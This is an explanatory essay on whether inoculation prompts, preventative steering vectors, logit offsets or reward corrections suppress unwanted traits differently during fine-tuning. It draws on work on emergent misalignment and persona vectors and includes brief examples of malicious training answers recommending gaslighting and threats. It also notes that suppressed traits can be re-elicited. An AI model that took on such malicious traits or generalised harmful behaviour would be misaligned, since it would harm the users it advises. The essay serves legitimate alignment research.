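# Does it matter where in a neural network a training-time intervention is applied?

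## What is added during training, and where it can go

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill or a manner of answering. The model often learns more from these examples than the trainer wants. Suppose the examples are several thousand answers to everyday questions that are useful (on topic, concrete, well organised) but malicious in tone. A model fine-tuned on them will tend to pick up both qualities. Some training methods try to keep the usefulness and lose the malice by adding something malicious to the model during fine-tuning and removing it before anyone uses the model. The addition may be a sentence in the prompt, a vector inside the network or an offset to the output scores. It is an open question whether the choice between these places matters.

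*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses data close to this case. In one example, a user asks for psychological techniques that would help someone become more open to different perspectives. The normal answer recommends active listening and exposure to varied viewpoints. A "medium" version keeps the numbered list but suggests finding the person's emotional vulnerabilities and using sleep deprivation. The "heavy" version recommends gaslighting, isolation and threats. The researchers also made a copy of the heavy data with every answer in capital letters, a harmless trait that the model should still learn when a method successfully blocks the malice.

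All the tests in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pair a desired trait with an undesired one, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. Measuring both matters because a learning rate of zero would also keep out the undesired trait, but only by preventing the model from learning anything.

### From a training example to a weight update

Take the heavy answer about gaslighting. A tokenizer splits the question and the answer into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token selects one row of a table of embeddings, a vector of *d* numbers, and this vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position: the running vector that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer ℓ as

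h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the stream (layer normalization, LN) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix W_U. The result is the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

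z = W_U · LN(h_L),  p = softmax(z)

Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The cross-entropy loss at a position is −log p(correct token). If the model gives "Gaslight" a probability of 0.01 at the start of the list, the loss is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. Whoever runs the training chooses which positions count toward the total loss. Grant and colleagues summed the loss over all tokens, including the user's, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuning service counts only the response.

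Then comes the backward pass, which computes the gradient: for every number in the network, how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. At the logits the gradient has a simple form, p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other token, so "Gaslight" gets −0.99. The chain rule carries this error back down through the layers, and each weight θ takes a small step against its own gradient:

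θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where L now stands for the loss and η is the learning rate. (Optimizers in common use, such as AdamW, also rescale the step for each weight.) On its way down, the backward pass also produces a gradient for the residual stream itself, ∂L/∂h. It shows which way the activations would have to move to lower the loss, but no step acts on activations directly. They move only because weights do.

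Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each large matrix W₀ and training a pair of thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

Here *r* is the rank, the width of the thin matrices, and α is a constant that scales their contribution. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at the first step. A square matrix of width 12,288, as in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 adapter for it has only about 49,000. Grant and colleagues used rank 64 and α = 128 on all seven linear matrices in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. In such a run, "which weights change" means which adapters grow and in what direction.

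### Three sites

The added object can enter this path at the start, in the middle or at the end:

- **Input:** a prompt c goes in front of the example x, and the model computes p(y | c, x) in place of p(y | x).
- **Hidden activations:** at layer ℓ, h_ℓ becomes h_ℓ + εv.
- **Output scores:** z becomes z + b before the softmax.

Fine-tuning with a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait is called inoculation prompting. In the main runs of Grant and colleagues, c is a short instruction to answer with malice, drawn at random for each example from a bank of three and placed before the user's first message. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that each position in these models can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. A prompt at the front can therefore influence every token after it, at every layer. The model has to interpret the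 instruction using its own weights before the instruction has any effect.

Preventative steering skips the interpretation. It adds v, a fixed list of *d* numbers, with strength ε. Grant and colleagues add it at the output of layer 20, at every token position, usually with ε = 2. In the forward pass, this changes the stream that the eight layers above receive, but not what the first twenty layers compute.

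The output site has the longest history, though mostly outside chat models. Researchers used it to try to keep question-answering and text-classification models from relying on dataset shortcuts. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) combines the main model with a deliberately biased one by adding their log-probabilities and applying the softmax to the sum. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) does the same with logits. A weak model, trained first and then frozen, supplies the offset b, and only the main model gets gradient updates. At test time the main model predicts alone, as it also does in *Look to the Right* (2022). A trainer can also correct the training objective itself. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a weighted score for the unwanted concept from the reward, r′ = r − λs. Its map of methods also includes data filtering, which has no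 site in the sense used here because it removes examples and adds nothing to the model.

The inoculation adapter of Riché and colleagues is a LoRA adapter trained beforehand on answers that show only the undesired trait. The trainer freezes it, attaches it at every adapted matrix while a new adapter learns the task, and then discards it. It changes the hidden activations in many layers at once, so it does not fit neatly at a single point. The change also depends on the input, whereas εv is the same for every token.

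Wherever the object is added, the trainer holds it fixed during fine-tuning and removes it before the model is used. The hope is that fine-tuning will build less of a trait into the weights if the object already supplies it. Steering a finished model, by contrast, requires the vector every time the model generates text. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods with the same vectors at the same layers. Its preventative steering added the vector during fine-tuning and then removed it, while its inference-time steering subtracted the vector from the original model during generation and left the weights unchanged. The opposite signs often confuse newcomers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of the work that introduced preventative steering, compares the training-time method to a vaccine.

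### How researchers make the vector and score the trait

The vector v is usually a persona vector. Grant and colleagues describe the recipe in enough detail to follow. The model answers a set of questions likely to bring out the trait, once under a system prompt that begins "You are an evil assistant" and continues with a more specific instruction, and once under "You are a helpful assistant." A second model, the judge, scores both answers for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a question only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. For the answers that survive, they record the residual stream at every layer and average it over the response tokens, leaving out the prompt. The persona vector at a layer is the difference of the two means:

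v = mean(h on trait answers) − mean(h on neutral answers)

This gives one vector per layer, and preventative steering normally uses only one of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows nearly the same steps for sycophancy and for hallucination (making up facts), again with plain helpfulness as the contrast. So v points towards the trait from ordinary assistant behaviour, not from unusually virtuous behaviour. Any other difference between the two sets of answers, such as a blunter style, will also end up in v. Anthropic checked that the vectors carry the trait by adding them to a model as it generated text. With the "evil" vector added, the model began to talk about unethical acts.

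A judge also measures the outcome of training. In Grant and colleagues' procedure, the fine-tuned model answers 20 open-ended questions ten times each. GPT-4.1-mini scores each answer from 0 to 100, given the question and a rubric, such as whether the response seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. Each score is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. The reported trait expression is the mean score over all 200 answers. A separate rubric scores coherence, because a model that produces incoherent text would otherwise appear harmless.

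On one question about conflicts between groups, the untouched model recommended dialogue and scored 0. A model fine-tuned on the heavy data without protection advised spreading misinformation and scored 100. One of the protected models proposed solutions favouring the majority group and scored 44. Mean scores don't show how much answers vary. Two of the fine-tuned models had means of about 32 and 33, but roughly a third of each model's answers scored 50 or more, so neither was mildly malicious throughout.

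Such a judge is quite reliable for comparing conditions, but less so for absolute scores. Grant and colleagues had a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rescore 192,000 answers. Of the 5,005 significant differences between conditions, 4,984 kept their direction and none significantly reversed. However, the second judge's scores on the evil trait were typically about 8 points higher, and for some conditions more than 30 points higher, so a score of 35 in one paper and 45 in another may mean the same thing. Some researchers instead report the share of answers that a judge classifies as showing the trait, which is not interchangeable with a mean score.

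### Two questions in one

The question of whether the site matters has two meanings. The first is whether training at a different site changes different weights, or the same weights in different directions. The second is whether it makes the finished model behave differently on questions unlike its training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) calls a domain out-of-domain if the fine-tuning data do not represent it, so for a model trained on bad medical advice, medical questions are in-domain and do-it-yourself questions are out-of-domain. The second meaning is the one that matters for safety, because fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can make a model harmful on many other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment.

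Answering one question does not settle the other. Doubling an attention layer's value matrix (and its bias, if it has one) and halving its output matrix changes millions of weights without changing any of the model's outputs. Conversely, two runs can change the same adapters by the same total amount but in different directions, producing models that start to behave differently as soon as the subject changes.

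Such models have the same training loss, because the loss measures only outputs on the training examples. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights and its malice is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the question is medical and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if it asks for advice and 0 otherwise. Every training example is a request for medical advice, with a target of 2. Both (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit perfectly, but on a request for cooking advice, the first gives malice 0 and the second gives 2. Gradient descent on both weights from zero would reach (1, 1), which also fits perfectly and gives 1 on cooking. If the trainer freezes w₂ at zero, training reaches (2, 0) instead, with the same data and final loss.

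Training minimizes the model's loss with the added object present, but the object is removed before users get the model. Two runs with objects at different sites could therefore finish at the same training loss and still behave differently after the objects are removed, even on the training questions.

Real networks show this kind of gap. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same medical data, updating all layers in one copy and only the last three in the other. Both learned to give unsafe medical advice, but in the examples they print, only the copy with all layers updated also gave unsafe advice on other subjects. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show the gap more cleanly in a small artificial world. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about the positions of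 cities, varying only the random seed, and the final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model on a new geometry task. Most learned it (median accuracy on familiar kinds of question was 0.89), but accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Models that failed on the new combinations fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that succeeded. The weights of models that generalized better tended to change less during fine-tuning (correlation −0.40). The experiment varied the seed, not an added object, so it shows that such gaps occur but leaves open whether moving an object from one site to another produces them.

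In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for runs with equal loss but different behaviour and found almost none. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, and searched for a run that was better aligned than another despite a lower training loss. The largest such gap was small, and it shrank as they scored more answers. Across most of their models and datasets, a lower loss went with more misalignment. Within a single recipe, then, the training loss may be a decent guide to behaviour outside the training data. But a schedule changes only the size of the training steps. All of these runs had the same trainable weights and the same computation from input to loss, whereas an added object changes that computation at the site where it is added.

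## The argument that the place makes no difference

In statistics, one cause "explains away" another when it already accounts for the evidence. A wet lawn suggests rain, but much less strongly to someone who knows the sprinkler was on. Bhalla and colleagues apply this idea to training. If a prompt or a vector already accounts for the malice in the training answers, training pushes the weights less toward producing it. On their account, the place of the intervention makes no difference in principle, because intervening in the data, the input, the activations or the loss changes the ideal result of training in the same way.

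### The ideal result of training

The argument starts from reinforcement learning. The model gives a response y to a prompt x, and a reward function assigns the response a number, r(x, y). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if training only maximised the average reward, the ideal model would give the highest-scoring response every time and nothing else. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

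maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model's probability distribution over responses (its "policy") and π₀ is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π. A larger β keeps the model closer to π₀.

The best policy follows in a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Fix the prompt, and add a multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

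r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + μ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This is an exponential tilt: the starting policy stays in place, and each response becomes more or less likely according to its reward. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s and researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

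For example, suppose the starting model answers maliciously 10% of the time, β is 1, and a malicious answer earns 4.39 more reward than a harmless one. The odds of a malicious answer are multiplied by exp(4.39), or about 81, which takes them from 1:9 to 9:1, so the best policy is malicious 90% of the time.

Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers has no explicit reward, but the formula still applies. Korbak and colleagues note that supervised training also minimises a divergence, here from the distribution of the training data. Bhalla and colleagues call that distribution q and define an implied reward, r = β log(q/π₀). Substituting this reward into the tilt cancels π₀, so the best policy is q itself. A dataset in which 90% of the answers are malicious therefore acts on this model like a reward of 4.39 for malice.

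### A separate term for each concept

A single reward mixes many qualities. Bhalla and colleagues treat it as a product of classifiers, one for each concept, where c_i(x, y) scores how far the response shows concept i. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log c_i(x, y) + K(x)

K(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can be ignored. If the trainer can remove the term for malice, the term for usefulness stays the same, which is the scheme's appeal. This depends on the concepts being statistically independent, an assumption Bhalla and colleagues state explicitly.

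A small change to the example shows what happens when usefulness and malice are correlated. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are useful, and training rewards usefulness enough to raise that share to 80%. Malice is still 10% overall in the starting model, but 18% of the useful answers are malicious and only 2% of the others. If the trainer then removes the malice term completely, malice is no longer rewarded, but the shift towards useful answers still raises the ideal model's overall malice rate from 10% to 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 2% = 14.8%.

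Many features occur together in real preference data, such as tables, bold text and emojis, and an intervention against one of these often changed the others too. Other behaviours depend on both the prompt and the response, such as flattering users who ask pseudo-profound questions about physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language summary by the same team, reports that the interventions could not fully remove this flattery. Bhalla and colleagues attribute their main failures to the assumption that concepts are independent. They suggest that future methods should model how concepts nest, for instance bold text within markdown and markdown within a general assistant style.

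### Four ways to deal with one term

The most direct option is to correct the reward to r′ = r − λs_u, where u is the unwanted concept and s_u estimates log c_u. The estimate can come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In the example, if we subtract 4.39 from the reward of every malicious answer, the best policy gives malicious answers 10% of the time.

A prompt or a steering vector works from the other side, by making the starting model more inclined to show u. Bhalla and colleagues measure the effect with a score:

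A_u(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, with the object) − log π₀(y | x)

An answer has a high score if the object makes it much more likely. If A_u is proportional to log c_u, the object supplies exactly the term that the training data would otherwise reward. The remaining reward is then the original reward minus a multiple of A_u, as before.

Data filtering removes or down-weights the examples or individual tokens that show u, so that u no longer predicts which answers the data favour. In practice, it differs from the other interventions because a filter on whole examples would leave nothing to train on if every answer were both useful and malicious. A prompt, a vector or a reward correction would keep the examples and whatever they teach about usefulness.

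The table shows the example for different strengths of prompt or vector. The training data are 90% malicious, and the starting model is 10% malicious without the prompt or vector. The middle column shows how far training must move the log-odds of malice to match the data while the prompt or vector is present. The last column gives the result if exactly the same change remains after the trainer removes it.

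| Malice of the starting model with the object present | Change left for the weights (log-odds) | Malice after training and removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no object) | +4.39 | 90% |
| 50% | +2.20 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 10% |
| 99% | −2.40 | 1% |

In the third row, malice needs no update. Usefulness still has to rise from 50% to 80%, a change of 1.39 in log-odds, as long as the object has no effect on it. In the last row, the object is too strong, and the finished model is less malicious than it was at the start. This resembles a rival description of preventative steering in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), in which the added vector forces training to compensate by shifting the weights away from the trait. For the model's outputs, the two descriptions differ only in how strong the object is, but they suggest different things about the training loss.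 Simple explaining away implies that the object should lower the loss. Grant and colleagues found that prompts do lower it, but that vectors can raise it at strengths that protect the model.

### How well a prompt and a vector match

The claim that prompts and vectors supply the same kind of term rests on Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements typical of a personality, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They put up to 128 example exchanges in the prompt and added a steering vector of varying strength m. With N examples, the log-odds of the answer that fits the personality closely followed

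log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. The vector shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, like a change in a prior belief, and the examples add evidence with diminishing returns. The two effects simply add up. On held-out steering strengths, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personalities. A trainer who needs a shift of 4.39 could, on this formula, get it from either source.

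This is good evidence for a common scale, but the setting was narrow. The answers were a single "Yes" or "No", and the prompts contained worked examples, whereas an inoculation prompt usually gives an instruction and the training answers run to paragraphs. Bigelow and colleagues also report that the effect was linear only within a limited range of strengths, that steering typically worked at just one or a few layers, and that it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. They fitted the formula to average behaviour, for concepts that are either present or absent, so A_u at best approximates log c_u on any particular answer. If a prompt asking for malice also makes the model terse, A_u includes the terseness, and the model is under less pressure to learn terseness during training, as well as malice.

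The match is looser still inside the network. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the exact condition under which an added vector and a prompt make the same update to a hidden state. This condition depends on the hidden state, so one fixed vector would have to satisfy a different equation at every token. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under mild assumptions, there is almost surely no prompt that produces the internal states of a steered model. The set of possible prompts is countable, so prompts can reach only scattered points in the continuous space of activations, and adding a steering vector almost never moves one of these points onto another. The theorem rules out only exact matches, but when Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts in three open models, the closest ones they found also produced states far from the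 steered ones. A prompt and a vector can still have similar effects on the output, but training starts from different activations in the two cases.

### From the trained model to the model without the object

The last column of the table depends on the assumption that a change learned with the object present carries over when the object is removed. The tilt formula cannot justify this assumption, because it gives the best policy for a model that can choose its distribution freely for every input, like a giant look-up table. Suppose someone fine-tuned such a table with a malicious instruction before each question. Training would change the entries for questions that begin with the instruction and leave all the others alone. Without the instruction, the model would be neither more malicious nor more useful than before training. The result would be the same if the added text were a sentence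 about the weather instead of a malicious instruction.

What a real model learns from one input carries over to others because the same weights process them all. Inoculation prompting depends on usefulness carrying over and on malice carrying over only to a limited extent. The table is right only if the effects of the object and the weight changes add up in log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues found that kind of additivity between prompts and vectors, but in a model with fixed weights, so their result does not show that it holds when training changes the weights.

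The appendix of Bhalla and colleagues avoids the problem by changing the method slightly. Their models learn by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and needs no separate reward model. For each pair, they write the corrected loss as

−log σ(β·Δ_θ + λ·ΔA_u)

where σ is the logistic function. Δ_θ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and ΔA_u is the difference in the object's score between the two. At the first step Δ_θ is zero, and the pressure to favour the preferred answer is proportional to σ(−λ·ΔA_u). Without the correction this is 0.5. If λ·ΔA_u is 4.39 it is about 0.012, roughly forty times weaker, though never quite zero.

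As written, though, this formula uses the prompt or vector only to calculate a fixed score with the starting model, and the model being trained runs without either. Steering and prompting both become corrections to the loss, and they differ only in how the trainer obtains the score. In preventative steering and inoculation prompting as people normally run them, the model being trained runs with the vector or prompt present. The formal equivalence is therefore strongest for a version of the methods in which the difference between sites has already disappeared.

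### The route to the optimum

Even where the ideal result is the same, training may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and they note that the model may be unable to produce the target with any setting of its weights. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares DPO with the older method of fitting a reward model and then optimising against it. Under ideal conditions the two methods have the same solution, but they take different paths to it and converge at different rates. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) drops the assumption that the policy is unrestricted and finds that DPO then learns the nearest reward function the weights can express. Which function is nearest depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data, and the result can reverse some of the preferences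 DPO was meant to learn. Similarly, interventions at two sites could produce different models even if their ideal result is the same.

Training runs are also short. In their experiments with planted traits, Bhalla and colleagues made one pass through about 260,000 preference pairs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The model showed the traits only if they also planted them in the earlier supervised stage, or if they used a lower β and a higher learning rate, which damaged general ability. After such a short run, how fast an intervention at each site changes the weights may matter as much as what weights it would eventually produce.

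Bhalla and colleagues themselves have a reservation about steering at a chosen layer. It prescribes one pathway, whereas a correction to the loss leaves training free to find any change in the weights that satisfies it. They write that "the model has an incentive to fight the intervention", meaning that gradient descent can lower the loss by making later layers respond less to the added direction, without changing the behaviour that the trainer cares about. They suggest this is why a refusal vector lost some of its effect on models trained with it. The vector held up better when they steered the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones, so the problem may lie partly in how they applied it. Still, the effect depends on where the vector is added, which the tilt formula cannot express because it contains no layers.

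The argument establishes that the four interventions have a common aim. A reward correction and its prompt-based or vector-based counterparts also lead to the same distribution over answers, given independent concepts, exact scores, an unrestricted model and enough training. But as in the toy model with two weights, many settings fit the training prompts equally well, and the formula doesn't determine which of them a real run will find or what the model will do on other subjects. It also doesn't determine how easily the trait can return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that in Qwen2.5 models trained with inoculation prompts, the unwanted behaviour became rarer by default but could still be elicited, especially by prompts that put the model in an internal state close to its state during training.

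## Which weights the gradient reaches from each place

Unlike the tilt formula, a training step depends on the network's layers. Two runs can start from the same weights, have the same loss, and still move the weights by different amounts. A network with two weights is enough to show how.

### Error times activity

Take one matrix W inside a network. It receives a vector a from below and outputs Wa. The single weight W_jk multiplies the k-th number in a and adds the result to the j-th output. If the loss changes by δ_j for each unit of change in that output, it changes by δ_j·a_k for each unit of change in the weight. For the whole matrix,

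∂L/∂W = δaᵀ

This is an outer product: a column of numbers times a row of numbers, giving a matrix with δ_j·a_k in row j and column k. Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, works it out one weight at a time for a small network. The activity a comes from below, in the forward pass. The error δ comes from above, in the backward pass, and in a simple stack of layers it follows the rule

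δ_ℓ = (W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ δ_{ℓ+1}) ⊙ σ′(s_ℓ)

where s_ℓ is the layer's output before its activation function, σ′ is the slope of that function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A weight gets no update if its input is silent, however large the error, and none if the error is zero, however active the input.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, apply the same formula to language models, where the gradient is a sum over token positions:

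∂L/∂W = Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ

Backpropagation through the unembedding matrix turns the error at the logits into a weighted sum of token embeddings, dominated by the target token's embedding. The residual stream carries this vector back to earlier layers. Katz and colleagues call the effect on a feed-forward block "imprint and shift". The update adds copies of the block's inputs to its first matrix or subtracts them, and it shifts the output of the second matrix towards the target token's embedding. If those inputs include a vector added to the residual stream, the copies include it too.

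An added object can alter a weight's update only through the error or the activity, and which of them changes depends on where the object is added. An offset to the logits enters after the last matrix, so it changes the error but not the activity that any matrix receives. A vector added at the output of layer ℓ changes only the error in layers up to ℓ, but it changes both the error and the activity in the layers above. A changed input can alter both throughout the network.

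In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) intervene at the output by training a classifier together with a deliberately biased model. The classifier's gradient has the usual form, except that the error is the difference between the correct label and the two models' combined prediction. If the biased model is already certain of the correct label, the error is zero and the classifier learns nothing from the example. If the biased model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

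### A network with two weights

Let the input be x, the hidden activation h = w₁x and the logit z = w₂h, with x, w₁ and w₂ all equal to 1. The probability of a malicious answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training example is malicious, so its label is 1 and the loss is −log p. The gradients are

∂L/∂w₂ = (p − 1)·h  and  ∂L/∂w₁ = (p − 1)·w₂·x

With nothing added, z is 1, p is 0.731 and the error has size 0.269. We then add 1 at the logit, at h or at x, take one gradient step of size 1, and remove the addition.

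| Where the trainer adds 1 | Loss | Size of error | Input to w₁ | Input to w₂ | Update to (w₁, w₂) | z after the step, without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1 | 1 | (0.269, 0.269) | 1.61 |
| Logit | 0.127 | 0.119 | 1 | 1 | (0.119, 0.119) | 1.25 |
| h | 0.127 | 0.119 | 1 | 2 | (0.119, 0.238) | 1.39 |
| x | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2 | 2 | (0.238, 0.238) | 1.53 |

All three additions raise the training logit from 1 to 2, so they have the same loss and the same error. Bigelow and colleagues derive their fixed shift in log-odds in a similar way, by assuming that the model decodes the concept linearly from its activations. The vector and the offset cannot be distinguished from the outputs alone.

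The updates still differ. The step raises z by 0.61 in the unprotected run. The rise is 41% as large with the addition at the logit, 63% as large with it at h, and 87% as large with it at x. An addition at x cuts the error by more than half but doubles the activity that both weights receive, and these two changes nearly cancel.

This order arises partly because h is a single number, so the addition and the natural activity share one channel. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions. Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the natural activity and has its own weight, w_v = 1, so that z = w₂h + w_v during training. All three weights then receive an update of 0.119, and z without the vector is 1.25, the same as with the logit offset. The rest of the learning goes into w_v, which has no effect once the vector is removed. How much a vector's lasting effect differs from an offset's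 therefore depends on how much the vector overlaps with ordinary activations. A persona vector overlaps with them because researchers compute it from them.

### Training to a target

The runs in the table also differ in how well they fit their examples. After the step, with the additions still in place, the training logits are 2.25 for the logit, 2.62 for h and 3.07 for x. The run with the most malice remaining is also the one that fits its example best, so it would be fairer to compare the runs after training them all to the same fit.

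With a label of exactly 1, training has no stopping point, because a larger logit always lowers the loss. Suppose instead that 90% of the training answers are malicious. The loss is then lowest at p = 0.9, a logit of 2.20. With a fixed logit offset b, training stops when w₁w₂ + b = 2.20. Removing the offset leaves a logit of 2.20 − b, which is 1.20 if b = 1 and 0.20 if b = 2. The second value is below the starting value of 1, so the intervention has overshot and left the model less malicious than it was before training.

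The same calculation for an addition of size b at x gives a final logit of 2.20/(1 + b), because the two weights multiply the addition along with the input. For an addition at h, the final logit depends on the path training takes. With small gradient steps, the difference between (w₁ + b)² and w₂² stays constant, which determines both weights.

| Site | Final (w₁, w₂), addition of 1 | Final logit without it | Final (w₁, w₂), addition of 2 | Final logit without it |
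|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (1.09, 1.09) | 1.20 | (0.44, 0.44) | 0.20 |
| h | (1.04, 1.08) | 1.12 | (0.93, 0.75) | 0.70 |
| x | (1.05, 1.05) | 1.10 | (0.86, 0.86) | 0.73 |

With an addition of 1, adding at x leaves the least malice and adding at the logit leaves the most, the reverse of the order after a single step. With an addition of 2, adding at the logit leaves by far the least malice. Overshoot begins at 1.20 at every site, because larger additions start the training logit above its target, which changes the sign of the error. Beyond 1.20, the sites differ in how far the final logit falls.

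The example is a derivation and gives no evidence about large models. It proves that updates can differ even when the losses are equal, and that runs with the same final fit can end with different weights and behaviour. The order of the sites depends on the starting values, the size of the addition and the stopping point, and there is no reason to expect the same order in a transformer.

### What changes in a transformer

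One part of the example carries over exactly to any architecture. For a given set of weights, an offset to the logits doesn't change the activations inside the network, because the model has already computed them, or the slopes that the backward pass uses. It changes only the error at the top. This holds within each training step, but after the first step the runs with and without the offset have different weights, so their activations differ too.

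A vector at layer ℓ likewise leaves the activations up to layer ℓ unchanged. The error that arrives there changes in a more complicated way than in the example, where it always passed back through the same w₂. In a transformer, the error passes back through attention patterns and nonlinear feed-forward units, whose slopes depend on the activations. Shifting the activations above the site therefore changes both the direction and the size of the error below it.

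**Normalisation.** Before each attention and feed-forward part, the model rescales the stream to a standard length. If the added vector is as long as h and at right angles to it, the rescaling shrinks h to about 71% of its former size in the next matrices' input. A vector can thus weaken the activity that carries everything else, including usefulness. Vectors that steer a model well can also be very long. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested vectors for a task such as English-to-Spanish translation. In the two settings they chose for a strong steering effect, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activations when the model performs the task naturally. These were not persona vectors, but they show that the layers above a site may receive input unlike any they normally get.

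**Attention.** All token positions share the same weights, so an error at one position changes the activations at others. Grant and colleagues write the change in the stream at position t after a small step as

Δh_t ≈ −η Σ_s J_t J_sᵀ ∇_s

Here ∇_s is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at position s, and J_t describes how the stream at position t changes with each weight at or below the layer. Weights above the layer are left out because they cannot affect the stream there. The activations do not simply move against their own gradient, though measurements in Qwen2.5 show that the two directions are related.

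Attention can also turn a constant addition into an effect that varies with the prompt. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) added vectors to the layers of an image generator, using the same vectors for every token and prompt. Much of the benefit reached the image through information that the image tokens took from the text tokens by attention. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the image tokens the text information from the unsteered model instead.

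**Prompts.** In the worked example, an input addition doubled x. A prompt adds tokens in front of the training text and leaves the text's own tokens unchanged. In models such as Qwen2.5, which encode word order inside the attention step, the first attention matrices therefore receive the same embeddings for the text's tokens as they would without a prompt. The activity at those tokens changes from the output of the first attention step onwards. The prompt's tokens also add their own terms to the gradient's sum over positions, so the matrices learn partly from activity that will be absent at test time. The prompt's features may also compete with the rest of the text for the learning, an effect that a single number x cannot represent.

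**Adaptive optimisers.** The example used plain gradient descent. Adam and AdamW divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. At the first step that estimate equals the size of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from negligible corrections, and all four rows of the first table would have the same update. The updates differ again at later steps, because the running estimate covers many examples. The update then depends on how large the gradient from malicious examples is relative to the gradients from others, and on whether it changes sign. An object that halves every gradient throughout training would have almost no effect under Adam.

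**LoRA.** When the original matrix is frozen, the gradient goes to the two thin matrices beside it:

∂L/∂B = (α/r)·δ(Aa)ᵀ  and  ∂L/∂A = (α/r)·Bᵀδaᵀ

B starts at zero, so A has no gradient at the first step and only B changes. B's gradient still depends on error and activity, but the activity is now Aa, the r numbers that A computes from a using its random starting values. An added vector v affects this first update through Av and through its effect on the error. Until A has had time to learn, each adapter can respond only to the directions that A passes through.

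### Two ways to cancel a vector

A strong enough vector makes the model more malicious during training than the data are. The error along the trait then changes sign, and gradient descent updates the weights to remove the surplus. If the vector is added at h, these updates can change the layers below h or the layers above it.

The layers below can learn to produce −εv. The sum that reaches the upper layers is then

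(h − εv) + εv = h

and the training outputs come out right. When the trainer removes the vector, the −εv stays behind, because it is now part of what the weights compute. The finished model's activations lie further from the trait than they did at the start, and this can suppress malice that the model had before training.

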